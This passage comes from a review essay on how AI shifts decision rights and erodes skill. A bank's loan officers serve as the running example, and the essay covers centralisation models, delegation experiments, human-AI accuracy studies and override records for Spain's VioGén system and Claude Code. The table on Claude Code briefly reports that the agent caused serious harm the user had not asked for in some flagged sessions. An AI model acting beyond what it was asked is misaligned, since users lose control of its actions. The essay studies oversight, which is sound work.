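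*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. The equations imply that, when little shared knowledge remains, a 1 percent fall in the reward for effort must reduce effort by more than 4 percent. With the cost of effort used in the earlier incentive examples, e²/2, effort falls only in proportion to the reward, so shared knowledge would shrink but never vanish.

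Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. She argues that adding an older generation would change its conclusions about stability. In a bank, senior officers train junior ones, and some would keep studying difficult cases even if the AI made it unnecessary. Those officers could protect the shared stock if enough of them stayed and the juniors had a reason to listen.

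### Recommendations that narrow the options

People may also lose control because repeated advice changes what they want. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) defines a person's agency as the total value of the goals that will be open to her in future, where a goal's value depends on how much it would add to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it. An AI preserves agency if it takes account of its effect on this total, with an extra penalty for every goal that loses value. Suppose three goals are worth 4, 3 and 3, and a recommendation changes them to 8, 1.5 and 1.5. The plain total rises from 10 to 11, but if goals that have lost value count only half, it falls to 9.5. A fixed penalty like this also halves goals that have barely lost value, so a goal that slips from 3 to 2.9 counts as 1.45.

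Mitelut and colleagues also simulated a person who chooses 10,000 times among four options with equal average rewards. When only random influences changed how much she valued each option, she kept choosing all four about equally often. They then added an AI that recommended the option it rated best and raised that option's value to her by 1/200 the size of the random influences, and one option came to dominate her choices. Random influences largely cancel out, so 10,000 of size 1 typically add up to about 100, while 10,000 nudges of 0.005 in the same direction add up to 50. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift an option's value preserved her range of choices.

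The simulation assumes that recommendations change what people value, so it is not evidence that they do. Researchers could look for this effect at the bank by checking whether officers who have used the same system for years propose fewer kinds of loan, even if they could still assess the kinds they no longer propose.

### What the decline depends on

The models of Huang and Vishnoi and of Caosun and Aral depend mainly on the assumptions that unused skill decays and that people learn little from using AI. If an officer studied the AI's reasoning on each file, delegation could train her. Huang and Vishnoi test this by adding a term that pulls her skill towards the AI's. With an AI skill of 0.8, a decay strength of 2 and a learning strength of 1, an officer who delegates everything keeps a skill of 0.27 instead of losing it all. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model rules out AI that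 builds skill, and that it leaves out new abilities such as evaluating AI output. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a related model, avoids part of the problem by defining AI as a substitute only when people don't use it purely as a tutor or verifier while still having to reason for themselves.

Much therefore depends on how an officer works with the AI. She is still practising if she reads the accounts and forms a view before looking at the recommendation, but not if she reads the recommendation first and signs. Huang and Vishnoi count every file as either independent or delegated, so their model leaves out an officer who checks the AI's work carefully.

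The model also assumes that the officer gets prompt and accurate feedback on both her own work and the AI's. Real officers learn the outcomes late and, as in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, only for some cases. Officers may then decide how much to rely on the AI based on its reputation or head office's instructions. The model can partly capture this by letting officers misjudge the AI's skill, and if they overrate it, more of them end up with low skill. But slow feedback should also make practice less instructive, which the model leaves out.

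The models differ on whether a decline can be reversed. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, if head office withdraws the AI before an officer has lost all her skill, she eventually recovers all of it. Recovery from a low level is slow. Climbing from 0.1 to 0.5 takes about four times as long as climbing from 0.4 to 0.5. In Caosun and Aral's model, workers recover half of what they lost in about 2.3 years. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the community may not recover, because once shared knowledge has fallen low enough, nobody finds it worthwhile to rebuild it, with or without AI. Of these models, theirs comes closest to the point of no return that Moon and Boudreaux report from other theories.

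### From lost skill to an empty right

None of these models includes decision rights, and a loan officer can make some decisions within her lending limit with little skill. For example, she can refuse to finance a casino on principle even if she cannot read its accounts. When a decision depends on judging credit, her right to make it loses its practical value only if no other person or tool can supply the judgement she lacks.

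The bank may have several substitutes, such as a senior colleague, an outside analyst or a second AI system. Each must be available before the decision is due and able to disagree with the first AI for good reasons. A second system trained on similar data may fail on the same loan applications, even if it comes from another vendor. A colleague who has used the same AI for ten years may be no better at judging the loan than the officer.

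A bank that wants to know whether lost skill has reduced its staff's authority therefore has to look beyond individual officers. Suppose none of its 50 officers can find errors in the AI's work any more, but they send a random fifth of their files to three specialists, who catch 60 percent of the errors in those files. The bank's staff still stop 12 percent of the AI's errors, but only the specialists exercise that control, although the officers still sign the loans.

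## Centralisation models: when decision rights move to other people

Formal authority can move from some people to others, just as control over the AI's errors passed to the three specialists. When loan officers lose the right to set loan terms, head office may gain it, and AI may do no more than make the transfer practical. Some economic models predict this shift to head office, while others predict that AI will move decisions down to the officers.

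### Ownership and effort

Property-rights theory, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published in 1986 and Hart and John Moore extended in 1990, starts from the fact that no contract can cover every situation. The owner of an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract omits, so ownership affects how much effort people make. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2021) gives the example of a wholesaler and a local retailer who need each other's effort but cannot specify it in a contract. If the wholesaler owns the shop, the retailer could lose it in a dispute, along with much of the benefit of knowing her customers, so she has less reason to get to know them. According to the theory, ownership should go to the party whose effort matters most.

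Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, apply this theory to AI and decision rights. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because nobody at the centre can have all the knowledge of the people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask how much of that argument still holds if AI can record and process this knowledge.

Their basic model has two local managers and a headquarters. At the bank, the managers would be loan officers, each with a portfolio of clients. Whoever owns a portfolio sets its terms. The three parties share their earnings according to the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds by joining, taken over every order in which the three could join. The officers can cooperate only through head office.

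Suppose an extra hour of an officer's work adds 1 to earnings when she and head office work on her portfolio together. Alone, she could achieve a share α of that, here 0.5. If head office directs both officers' portfolios together, the hour adds λ, here 3, perhaps because head office can see that both officers lend to farms that supply the same dairy. Her reward for the hour, excluding a component that is the same in every case, is as follows.

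| Who owns the portfolio | Who has the knowledge of its clients | Officer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | Officer | 1/6 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.42 |
| Head office | Officer | 1/6 × 1 = 0.17 |
| Head office | Head office | 1/6 × 3 = 0.50 |

As long as only the officers know their clients, head office gains nothing by owning the portfolios, and its ownership removes the fallback that made the officers' effort worthwhile. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that the officers should own the portfolios in this case. Once the knowledge can move to head office, central ownership is certain to be better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α, which is 2.5 here.

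AI can make the knowledge transferable. If a system transcribes an officer's client meetings, her hunch about a plant closure can be in the bank's database the same day. The model treats this as a single transfer, but such knowledge soon goes out of date, and someone still has to talk to clients to update it.

### How much head office can process

Head office also needs the capacity to use what it receives. With N officers and the capacity to process K portfolios, central ownership is certain to be better if

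λ > (N ÷ K) × [1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)].

For 100 officers and an α of 0.5, λ must exceed 7.6 if head office can process 20 portfolios, but only 1.5 if it can process all 100. If central direction doubles the value of an officer's work (λ = 2), the condition holds once head office can process 76. An AI that raises head office's capacity from 20 portfolios to 80 could therefore lead to the officers losing their decision rights, even if it provides no new information about any client.

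The formula compares only the cases where head office takes over every portfolio or none. A real bank that could process 50 portfolios might centralise those and leave the rest decentralised. The formula also assumes that λ does not depend on how many portfolios head office coordinates.

A larger difficulty is that the bank already owns all the loan officers' portfolios, so the theory fits a franchisee or an independent broker better than an employee. The closest thing an officer has to a fallback is the set of clients who would follow her to another bank.

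In this model, AI makes knowledge easier to move and increases head office's capacity, but it is not a party to the bargain, so any authority the officers lose goes to head office by assumption. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig define transformative AI as able to do all the cognitive work that people can, which makes it less obvious that the people at head office would still make the decisions.

One of their cases shows both kinds of transfer. From 1987, a satellite network gave Walmart's headquarters sales data from every store, and by 1991 its software was generating replenishment orders for each one. Central category managers took over store managers' decisions about which items to stock and in what quantities, while the software took over the routine ordering. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite rising concentration in American industries, but a firm can grow without its local managers deciding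 any less.

### Knowledge that moves outwards

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to record. In a franchise, headquarters often has the skill in marketing and supply chains, while a manual already covers many of the local decisions. If AI gave franchisees that skill, they might no longer need headquarters. A restaurant owner, for example, could do demand forecasting that once required a large company's resources.

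Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but expect the gains from coordination to outweigh this where local decisions depend heavily on each other. Their own formula shows how much Goldfarb's point could matter. Suppose AI raised α from 0.5 to 1, so that an officer could achieve as much alone as with head office. Even if head office could process all 100 portfolios, λ would have to exceed 2.02 to guarantee that centralising is worthwhile, so doubling value through central direction would no longer be enough.

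The two sides disagree partly about what to count. Both mention Sam Altman's prediction of billion-dollar companies with a single employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see one person controlling what used to take a large staff, while Goldfarb sees an individual able to compete with large corporations. The first reading is more relevant to employees, because a loan officer who could run a small bank by herself still needs her employer's permission to set an interest rate.

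Delay also limits centralisation, even if everyone has the same aims. In *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026), a wider snapshot of the network improves coordination but arrives later. If head office needs a week to assemble a consistent picture of every portfolio, an officer who heard this morning that a client has lost a contract may make a better decision than head office would.

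### Cheap knowledge and cheap questions

In models of knowledge hierarchies, who makes a decision depends on who knows the answer. In Luis Garicano's model of 2000, workers learn to handle common problems and pass the rest up to managers. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) uses a simplified version with three assumptions: someone in the organisation must solve every problem, learning to solve more kinds of problem costs more, and every question takes up a manager's time.

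Suppose it would cost a bank 0.4 to teach a loan officer every kind of application, and 0.5 to have managers answer questions about all her applications. If she learns a share z of the kinds, starting with the most common, suppose she refers (1 − z)² of her applications to managers. The bank chooses z to minimise its total cost, 0.4z + 0.5(1 − z)².

| | Kinds of application she learns | Applications passed up |
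|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 60% | 16% |
| Learning costs half as much | 80% | 4% |
| Asking costs half as much | 20% | 64% |
| Both cost half as much | 60% | 16% |

Decisions move down the hierarchy when knowledge becomes easier to acquire, and up when communication becomes easier. Bloom and colleagues illustrate this with nurses, who can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, and ambassadors, who could decide on war and peace when messages home took too long. They also find the pattern in data on American and European manufacturers. AI can make both knowledge and communication easier, for instance by explaining an unusual lease to an officer and by summarising her file so that a manager can decide in a minute. Only the relative difficulty of acquiring knowledge and communicating matters in the example, so a general claim that AI "makes information cheaper" doesn't predict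 who will decide.

The technology in this model has no autonomy, so decisions can move only to other people. But the bank's files would show fewer referrals whether the officer had learned about leases or simply accepted the AI's answers. In the second case, the decision has moved from the manager to the AI.

### AI as colleague or adviser

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) let AI take a position in the hierarchy. Each person can solve a certain share of problems alone and, without AI, becomes either a worker who handles routine cases or a solver who handles the exceptions. An autonomous AI can do either job, while a non-autonomous AI can only advise. In the model, computing power is plentiful and every copy of the AI has the same level of knowledge.

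In the illustrations, knowledge is spread evenly across the population, and a question takes half the time a worker needs for a whole task. A "basic" AI can solve 42.5 percent of problems and an "advanced" one 85 percent. Solving the model's equations for these values gives the following division of people.

| | Routine work with help | Working alone | Handling exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 0% | 24% |
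| Basic, autonomous | 42% | 11% | 47% |
| Advanced, autonomous | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| Advanced, advice only | 98% | 0% | 2% |

The basic autonomous AI takes over routine work and needs people to handle what it can't solve, so the share of people handling exceptions almost doubles. The advanced autonomous AI competes with the human experts and pushes some of them back into routine work. Restricting the advanced AI to advice leaves even fewer people working as experts, because an AI that may only advise costs almost nothing to consult and creates no work for people to supervise. About 73 percent of people then take their hard cases to the AI, compared with 35 percent when it is autonomous. The restriction lowers total output, though the least knowledgeable people earn more.

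Ide and Talamàs model a whole economy in which people change jobs freely, and they do not discuss decision rights. Their results are still relevant, because even an AI that is only allowed to advise can have real authority over the cases a worker finds hardest, where she is poorly placed to judge its answers.

### One hundred officers, three managers

Suppose the bank has 100 officers, who each set interest rates and repayment periods for their own 100 clients. Head office then introduces a central model that sets the terms for all 10,000 clients, under a policy that three managers write by majority vote. Under the rulebook, the model counts as a tool for applying the policy.

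| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People with formal authority over loan terms | 100 | 3 |
| Human share of those with formal authority | 100% | 100% |
| Loans whose terms a person sets directly | 100% | 0% |
| People who must agree to settle one client's terms | 1 | 2 |

The human share of decision-making is unchanged if the bank counts the policy and zero if it counts the individual loans. Neither figure reflects that 97 fewer people have a say. Moon and Boudreaux's metrics would also mislead if the bank applied them to one client at a time, because the minimal decisive coalition has grown from one person to two and is still entirely human. The bank has to compare coalitions across all its clients to see that the same three people now settle everything. A law that requires human oversight might not help the officers, because the three managers could provide that oversight.

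Even the number of people with formal authority can mislead. If the three managers take over 80 percent of the loan decisions and leave the rest to the 100 officers, that number rises from 100 to 103. A better measure, adapted from the study of market concentration, is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each person's share of the decisions. It is 100 when the 100 officers share the decisions equally, and falls to 4.7 when the managers split their 80 percent equally and the officers split the rest equally.

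The managers' real authority depends on how much their policy leaves open. If it fixes the grading rules and the interest rate for each credit grade, the model only applies them. If it tells the model to maximise profit with rates between 4 and 9 percent, the model sets each client's rate within the range the managers chose.

### Clampdowns after rapid delegation

Authority may also return to the centre because AI works badly. *When Task Structure Is Ignored*, a simulation study in the International System Dynamics Conference's *Conference Proceedings* (2026), models an organisation under pressure to show quick progress with generative AI. The organisation divides limited resources between enabling delegation and first understanding the work, which includes specifying tasks, measuring results and redesigning the workflow.

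If delegation grows faster than that understanding, hidden risks accumulate. The organisation reacts late and imposes strict controls, and requests for central support build up. The study calls this a centralisation spiral. At the bank, officers might let AI agents draft loan contracts for a year before someone discovers a faulty clause in hundreds of them. Head office would then require central approval for every use of an agent, and both the officers and the agents would lose discretion.

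The simulations also produce a "delegation treadmill", in which there is plenty of AI activity but little benefit, and a path on which AI use grows safely. Spending a larger share of resources on understanding the work makes the safe path more likely, especially when hype is high or the organisation tolerates little risk. Spending too much on understanding can slow useful adoption, and the benefit often peaks at an intermediate split of resources. The study varies its assumptions widely but reports no fit to data from real organisations, so it shows that a clampdown could follow rapid delegation, but not how often this happens.

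### Telling managers' control from the AI's

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest testing whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions. A fall in the officers' authority would not show whether that authority moved to other people, as in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's account, or to AI. Changing the policy and the model separately would be more informative.

In one of Dixon's simulations, a stricter risk penalty reduced the authority delegated to the AI while the AI's outputs stayed the same. Whoever sets the penalty therefore controls how much the AI decides. The bank could check for similar control by running the same past applications through its model under two policies, and then through two vendors' models under the same policy.

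Suppose the average interest rate is 6 percent. A stricter policy raises it to 7 percent, while a change of model vendor raises it only to 6.1, so the managers evidently control the average. But if the change of vendor also gives a third of the clients noticeably different terms, the choice of model largely determines who pays more and who pays less. Managers who look only at averages may not know this.

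The comparison could still overstate the managers' real authority if an AI drafted the policies. The bank would need the drafting history to see which alternatives the managers considered and what they changed. It could also ask the managers to write down the terms they want for a sample of clients before they see the model's answers. If the model's terms differ widely from theirs and the managers cannot change the model's terms by rewriting the policy, they have formal authority over the loans but little real authority.

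## Controlled experiments on authority, effort and skill

In most of the models, people value a decision right only for the results it gets them. The three managers who write the bank's lending policy would therefore give up that right if someone else's choices gave them better results. The models also assume that people work less when their effort matters less, and that unused skill fades. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions in experiments that randomly assign people to different conditions, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

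### Holding on to authority

In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a computer game with 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich. A boss and a worker see 36 cards. One card lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. The other 35 are the boss's favourite, the worker's favourite and 33 cards that pay nothing. Each favourite pays 40 points to the player who prefers it and either 20 or 35 to the other.

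At the start of each round, the boss decides whether to keep the right to pick the card or give it to the worker for that round. Each player then chooses a search effort from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of seeing what every card pays. The cost rises with the square of the effort, up to 25 points. The player without the right to pick can only recommend a card.

| Boss's points from worker's favourite | Worker's points from boss's favourite | Rounds in which the boss delegated | Boss's average earnings, keeping the right | Boss's average earnings, delegating |
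|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 16% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 14% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | 36% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 43% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

A boss who cared only about points would never delegate in the first two rows and always delegate in the last two. Bosses in the experiment rarely delegated in the first two rows. In the last two, they kept the decision right most of the time, even though those who delegated earned 30 and 45 percent more.

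Bosses chose whether to delegate, so some of that difference may come from the kind of people who did. But Fehr and colleagues also asked the bosses how hard they expected the worker to search. Based on those expectations, 68 percent of the decisions to keep the right in the third row, and 92 percent in the fourth, should have earned the boss fewer points than delegating. More practice helped only a little. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, bosses still delegated in only 56.5 percent of the last 25 rounds.

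Bosses seem reluctant to delegate partly because they dislike being overruled. Once a boss has delegated, the worker's favourite card earns her the same points whether or not she knew of a better one. Yet bosses who had known of a better card and watched the worker pick another were less likely to delegate in the next round, by roughly 13 to 22 percentage points in the regression estimates, depending on the controls. Bosses also delegated more in a version where they never learned what the cards paid, and so could not be overruled, even though delegating was worth less there.

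### Putting a price on the right

A reluctance to delegate could also reflect caution about risk. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separate this caution from a desire to keep control by measuring how much each person values the right itself. A participant first states the least search effort she would require from the other player before giving up the choice. At that level she is indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up, and each option amounts to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. Later she values the same two gambles with no decision right attached.

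Suppose a loan officer can make a decision herself, with a 60 percent chance of earning €100, or delegate it. She would delegate only if that gave her at least a 75 percent chance of €90. Later, she prices the same two gambles with no decision attached, and would sell the first for €55 and the second for €64. She valued them equally when the first included the right to decide, so that right must have been worth €9 to her. Her attitude to risk cannot explain the difference, because it affects both prices.

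On average, participants in Bartling and colleagues' experiment valued the gamble from delegating about 17 percent more than the one from keeping control. Most of them were therefore willing to pay more for the right to decide than it earned them.

The incentive models leave out this loss. An officer who loses her lending limit to a better-informed AI may be worse off even if her pay and results improve. Avoiding the same loss also gives head office a reason to keep decisions that it would do better to leave to the branches or to an AI.

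The other party in both experiments was a person. Officers might mind losing a decision to software less, because no colleague gains at their expense, or they might find it more humiliating. The prices also apply only to giving up a right altogether. An officer who approves an AI's recommendations without reading them still holds her right, and may feel she has given up nothing. People who are strongly attached to their decision rights could therefore resist a rule change that removes those rights, yet still not read the files.

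### Working under someone who can overrule you

Fehr and colleagues' game also tests whether the risk of being overruled lowers effort, as the incentive models assume. The basic mechanics worked largely as predicted. Bosses who kept the right to decide and knew what the cards paid always picked their own favourite, while those who did not know followed the worker's recommendation in 94 percent of cases. In those cases the worker had real authority without formal authority, much as Aghion and Tirole described.

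Effort moved in the direction the model predicts, but further. In the second row of the table, the model predicts an effort of 55 for a boss who kept the right and 25 for the worker. The actual efforts were about 65 and 15. At those levels, the chance that only the worker is informed falls from the predicted 11 percent to about 5 percent. Across the treatments, between 30 and 50 percent of the players without the right did not search at all, although an effort of 5 would have cost them only about 0.06 points.

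Fehr and colleagues suggest that these players wanted to avoid regret. A player who pays to search and finds the best card will regret searching if the other player then chooses a different one.

The case for leaving decisions with people is stronger if they work harder when they are in charge and less hard when they are not. In the earlier example based on Athey and colleagues' model, with an AI that is informed 70 percent of the time, the bank's payoff was 0.006 higher if the AI decided. If the officer's effort were ten points higher when she had the decision and ten points lower when the AI had it, the bank's payoff would be about 0.03 higher if she decided. Ten points is a rough figure from students playing against other students, and officers may respond differently to an AI.

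### Does a better AI make people work less?

Two experiments varied the AI output people saw but left the final decision to them. The experiments test the checking model and the half of Athey and colleagues' model in which the human decides.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each to judge 44 applications for a software job. The recruiters had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from an international skills survey. One group had no AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75 percent, 85 percent or 100 percent of the time, and they knew which of the three they had. The recruiters practised on the first twelve applications, with feedback, and the analysis covers the remaining 32. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

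Recruiters with the 75 percent system spent more time on each application than those with the 85 percent system, opened more sections of the CVs, and followed the AI less often. Their decisions were also more accurate, and Athey and colleagues had shown in theory that a worse system could have this effect. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were. When decisions were scored simply as right or wrong, recruiters with the 75 percent system still did better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

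Recruiters did better with either system than with no AI, and best with the perfect one. The advantage of the 75 percent system came mostly from experienced recruiters, who tended to think for themselves. That habit hurt them when the AI was perfect, because every departure from its advice was a mistake.

The systems were conventional prediction algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier experiment, before today's language models. They came from different engineers, so they probably failed on different applications. If the 75 percent system's errors were easier to spot, some of its advantage would not be due to effort.

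*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* describes a larger experiment on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw a probability that it was true, based on the answers of GPT-4o, then a leading model. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20.

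Participants who saw the AI's assessments spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50 percent. The advice may not explain all of this difference. People who worked without the assessments also tended to be more accurate on statements where the AI was confident, which suggests that those statements were easier.

Unlike in the recruiting experiment, the loss of effort was too small to cancel the benefit of better information. In a second round, reported in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) compared several ways of dividing the work. They had announced in advance that 2,000 people would take part, judging eight statements under each arrangement.

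| Who decides | Do people see the AI's assessment? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | No | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Yes | 74.9% |

People who had GPT-4o's help and made the final decision were slightly less accurate than GPT-4o alone, which would have been right 73.3 percent of the time. They lost accuracy when GPT-4o was confident, and would have done better to copy its answer whenever it put the chance that a statement was true below 33 percent or above 69 percent. This happened mainly because they were overconfident in their own knowledge. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true.

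The fact-checkers' behaviour does not fit the checking model well. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker errs only by accepting wrong answers. The fact-checkers rejected too many right answers, even on statements they spent less time on. They worked less without handing over the decision, so time spent is a poor measure of who has real authority.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists made a similar mistake. Showing them AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, whereas giving them more information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, which is the double-counting problem raised earlier.

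Both the recruiting and the fact-checking experiments support the assumption that people put in less work when the AI looks more reliable. Their results differ on whether this makes decisions worse, possibly because the fact-checkers saw a separate probability for every statement, so they could save effort where the AI was likely to be right and search harder where it was unsure. A recruiter who knows mainly that her system is right 85 percent of the time has less information for deciding which CVs to read closely. The pay also differed. The fact-checkers earned money for each correct answer, while most of a recruiter's income from the job was a fixed hourly wage.

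In the fact-checking results, the biggest improvement came from taking some decisions away from people altogether. Because people used their formal authority too much, an employer who cared only about accuracy would have had a good reason to reduce it.

The case for keeping people involved has also weakened as AI has improved. Using data on how people responded in 2024, the researchers estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best arrangement would still leave a substantial share of statements to people, though a far smaller one than before, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Nobody reran the experiment with the new model, so the estimate assumes that people would react to a given probability as they did in 2024.

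### What people can do after the AI is gone

To measure skill, an experiment has to test people without the AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software engineers, most early in their careers, to complete coding tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A random half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the assisted group averaged 50 percent while the others averaged 67 percent. The assisted group had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

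The gap was widest on debugging questions, the part of the test closest to checking an AI's work. If the same thing happened at the bank, new officers who learned the job with an AI would be weakest at checking its work, which is what the bank most needs them to do.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain concepts or the code it had written averaged about 65 percent or more, while those who left most of the work to it averaged below 40 percent. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these habits, and curious engineers may both ask more questions and remember more.

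In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) varied the assistant's design. Nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints prepared by teachers, or without AI. Both assistants ran on GPT-4, which is now an old model. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but its users did 17 percent worse in a later exam without AI than pupils who had practised without AI. The tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent and left exam results about the same as practising without AI.

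AI can also improve learning. Kestin and colleagues (2025, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*) gave Harvard physics students some lessons through an AI tutor and others in class. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. Their teachers had built the tutor around the course, and it guided students through each problem one step at a time.

These results support the repeated-use models' idea that people learn less from work they pass to an AI. They also support the objection that people can learn from the AI itself. A bank could use the same underlying model to fill in the credit assessment for an officer or to give her questions about the one she wrote.

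The participants, however, were all learning something new. The models of Huang and Vishnoi and of Caosun and Aral also predict that experienced people lose skills they already have. This loss takes months or years, so a quiz after an hour of coding cannot detect it. The experiments also did not let people adjust their reliance on AI over a long period as their own ability changed. That feedback produces the split between high and low skill in Huang and Vishnoi's model, so the split remains untested here. The experiment with recruiters did not test it either. Dell'Acqua reports that those with the 75 percent system learned to work with it better, but their accuracy barely changed between the first and second halves of the main task, and nobody tested them afterwards without it.

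### Stakes, time and rules

A session of Fehr and colleagues' main game lasted about an hour and paid players an average of 33.50 Swiss francs. Players met a new partner at random in each round, so no boss could build a reputation for rarely overruling workers. Officers who know their boss well may therefore be less discouraged than the players were.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters had even less to lose. An officer who approves a bad loan may have to explain it to her manager, and she could lose her job if she approves too many. In the worked example of the checking model, doubling her loss from a wrong decision was enough to make her do the work herself. But career concerns also encourage her to accept the AI's answer, because a default is visibly her mistake if she overrode the AI and easier to excuse if she followed it. An experiment with a $20 bonus for accuracy provides little evidence about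 which pressure would be stronger.

The participants also could not change the rules. The experimenters decided who held each decision right and which AI people could use. In Fehr and colleagues' experiment, bosses who gave up their authority got it back at the start of the next round. At the bank, head office makes these choices and may revise them after looking at the officers' results. If officers read less and the AI's record looks good, head office may raise the AI's lending limit, and the officers will then have fewer files to practise on.

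## Organisational records of who decides

Unlike the experiments, records from real organisations cover decisions that have serious consequences and are made over years, under rules that the organisation can change. But the people in these records were not randomly assigned to different conditions, so their override rates are hard to interpret.

Figures relevant to the models exist for two systems that formally leave the decision to a person, VioGén and Claude Code. Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code for its users.

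| Decision | Formal decider | Date of figure | How often people overrule the system | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman's risk level | Police officer | 2014, repeated in 2024 | About 5% of scores | 55 of 98 homicide victims in a judicial review had a negligible or low score |
| Whether Claude Code may take an action | User | 2026 | 3% of requests | Serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions |
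| Whether to accept Claude Code's plan | User | 2026 | 39% of plans | – |

The Spanish figures describe a statistical system that the government has since replaced. The Claude Code figures are recent, but they come from the company that sells the product.

### Spanish police and the VioGén score

When a woman files a complaint, an officer fills in a questionnaire. The 2019 version had 35 indicators, including whether the man had used a weapon and whether he had threatened to kill her. The system adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels. The level determines how much protection the police give her and how soon they reassess the case, from within three days at the highest level to every 60 days at the second lowest. According to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the order that introduced the system's successor, police had carried out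 more than 7.1 million assessments by January 2025.

Officers can change the level the system assigns, but they keep it about 95 percent of the time. The evidence for this figure is weaker than its many citations suggest. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditing organisation Eticas, takes it from a source published in 2014. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026), a legal analysis, takes it from Eticas. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, attributes it to Spanish officials. The officials may have had newer data, or they may have repeated the old figure even though the ministry had since revised the questionnaire.

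Eticas also writes at one point that 95 percent of *officers* left the score unchanged, which is different from saying that 95 percent of scores were left unchanged. If every officer overruled one score in twenty, 95 percent of scores would be unchanged, but no officer would have accepted every score.

According to Eticas, officers can raise the system's score but not lower it, so the score is a minimum. In the terms of the voting models, an officer is decisive for moving a woman from low to medium risk, but not for the reverse.

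However, officers went below the floor at least once. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which a woman asked the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk as low, but the officers recorded the lowest level without making further enquiries. In 2020 a court held the Interior Ministry responsible for the poor protection she received. The rule may have been different when the officers assessed her, but the case still shows that an override is not proof of careful review.

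The override rate also misses some of the officers' influence, because they supply the answers the system uses to calculate the score. An officer who fears for a woman could raise her score by marking a doubtful indicator as present, and the ministry would not count this as an override.

The officer and the algorithm also rely on the same interview. Sanz Gallardo notes that women often withhold important information from the police because they are afraid, depend on the man's income or worry about their migration status. If a woman does not mention a death threat, neither the officer's judgement nor the system's score will reflect it. The checking model's assumption that the two fail independently is therefore doubtful here, and an officer who carefully rereads the interview may not find the error.

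### What happened to the women

Some of the low scores were badly wrong. The Star reports that 14 percent of women the system rated low risk, and 8 percent of those it rated negligible risk, later reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 victims had a negligible or low score.

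The score still contained useful information. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), about 85 percent of the women in active cases in November 2024 were rated as facing little risk. Among the victims in the reviewed killings, 56 percent had such a rating, which put them in the groups that received the least protection. The comparison is rough because the killings took place in different years, but it suggests that the system tended to give higher ratings to women in greater danger.

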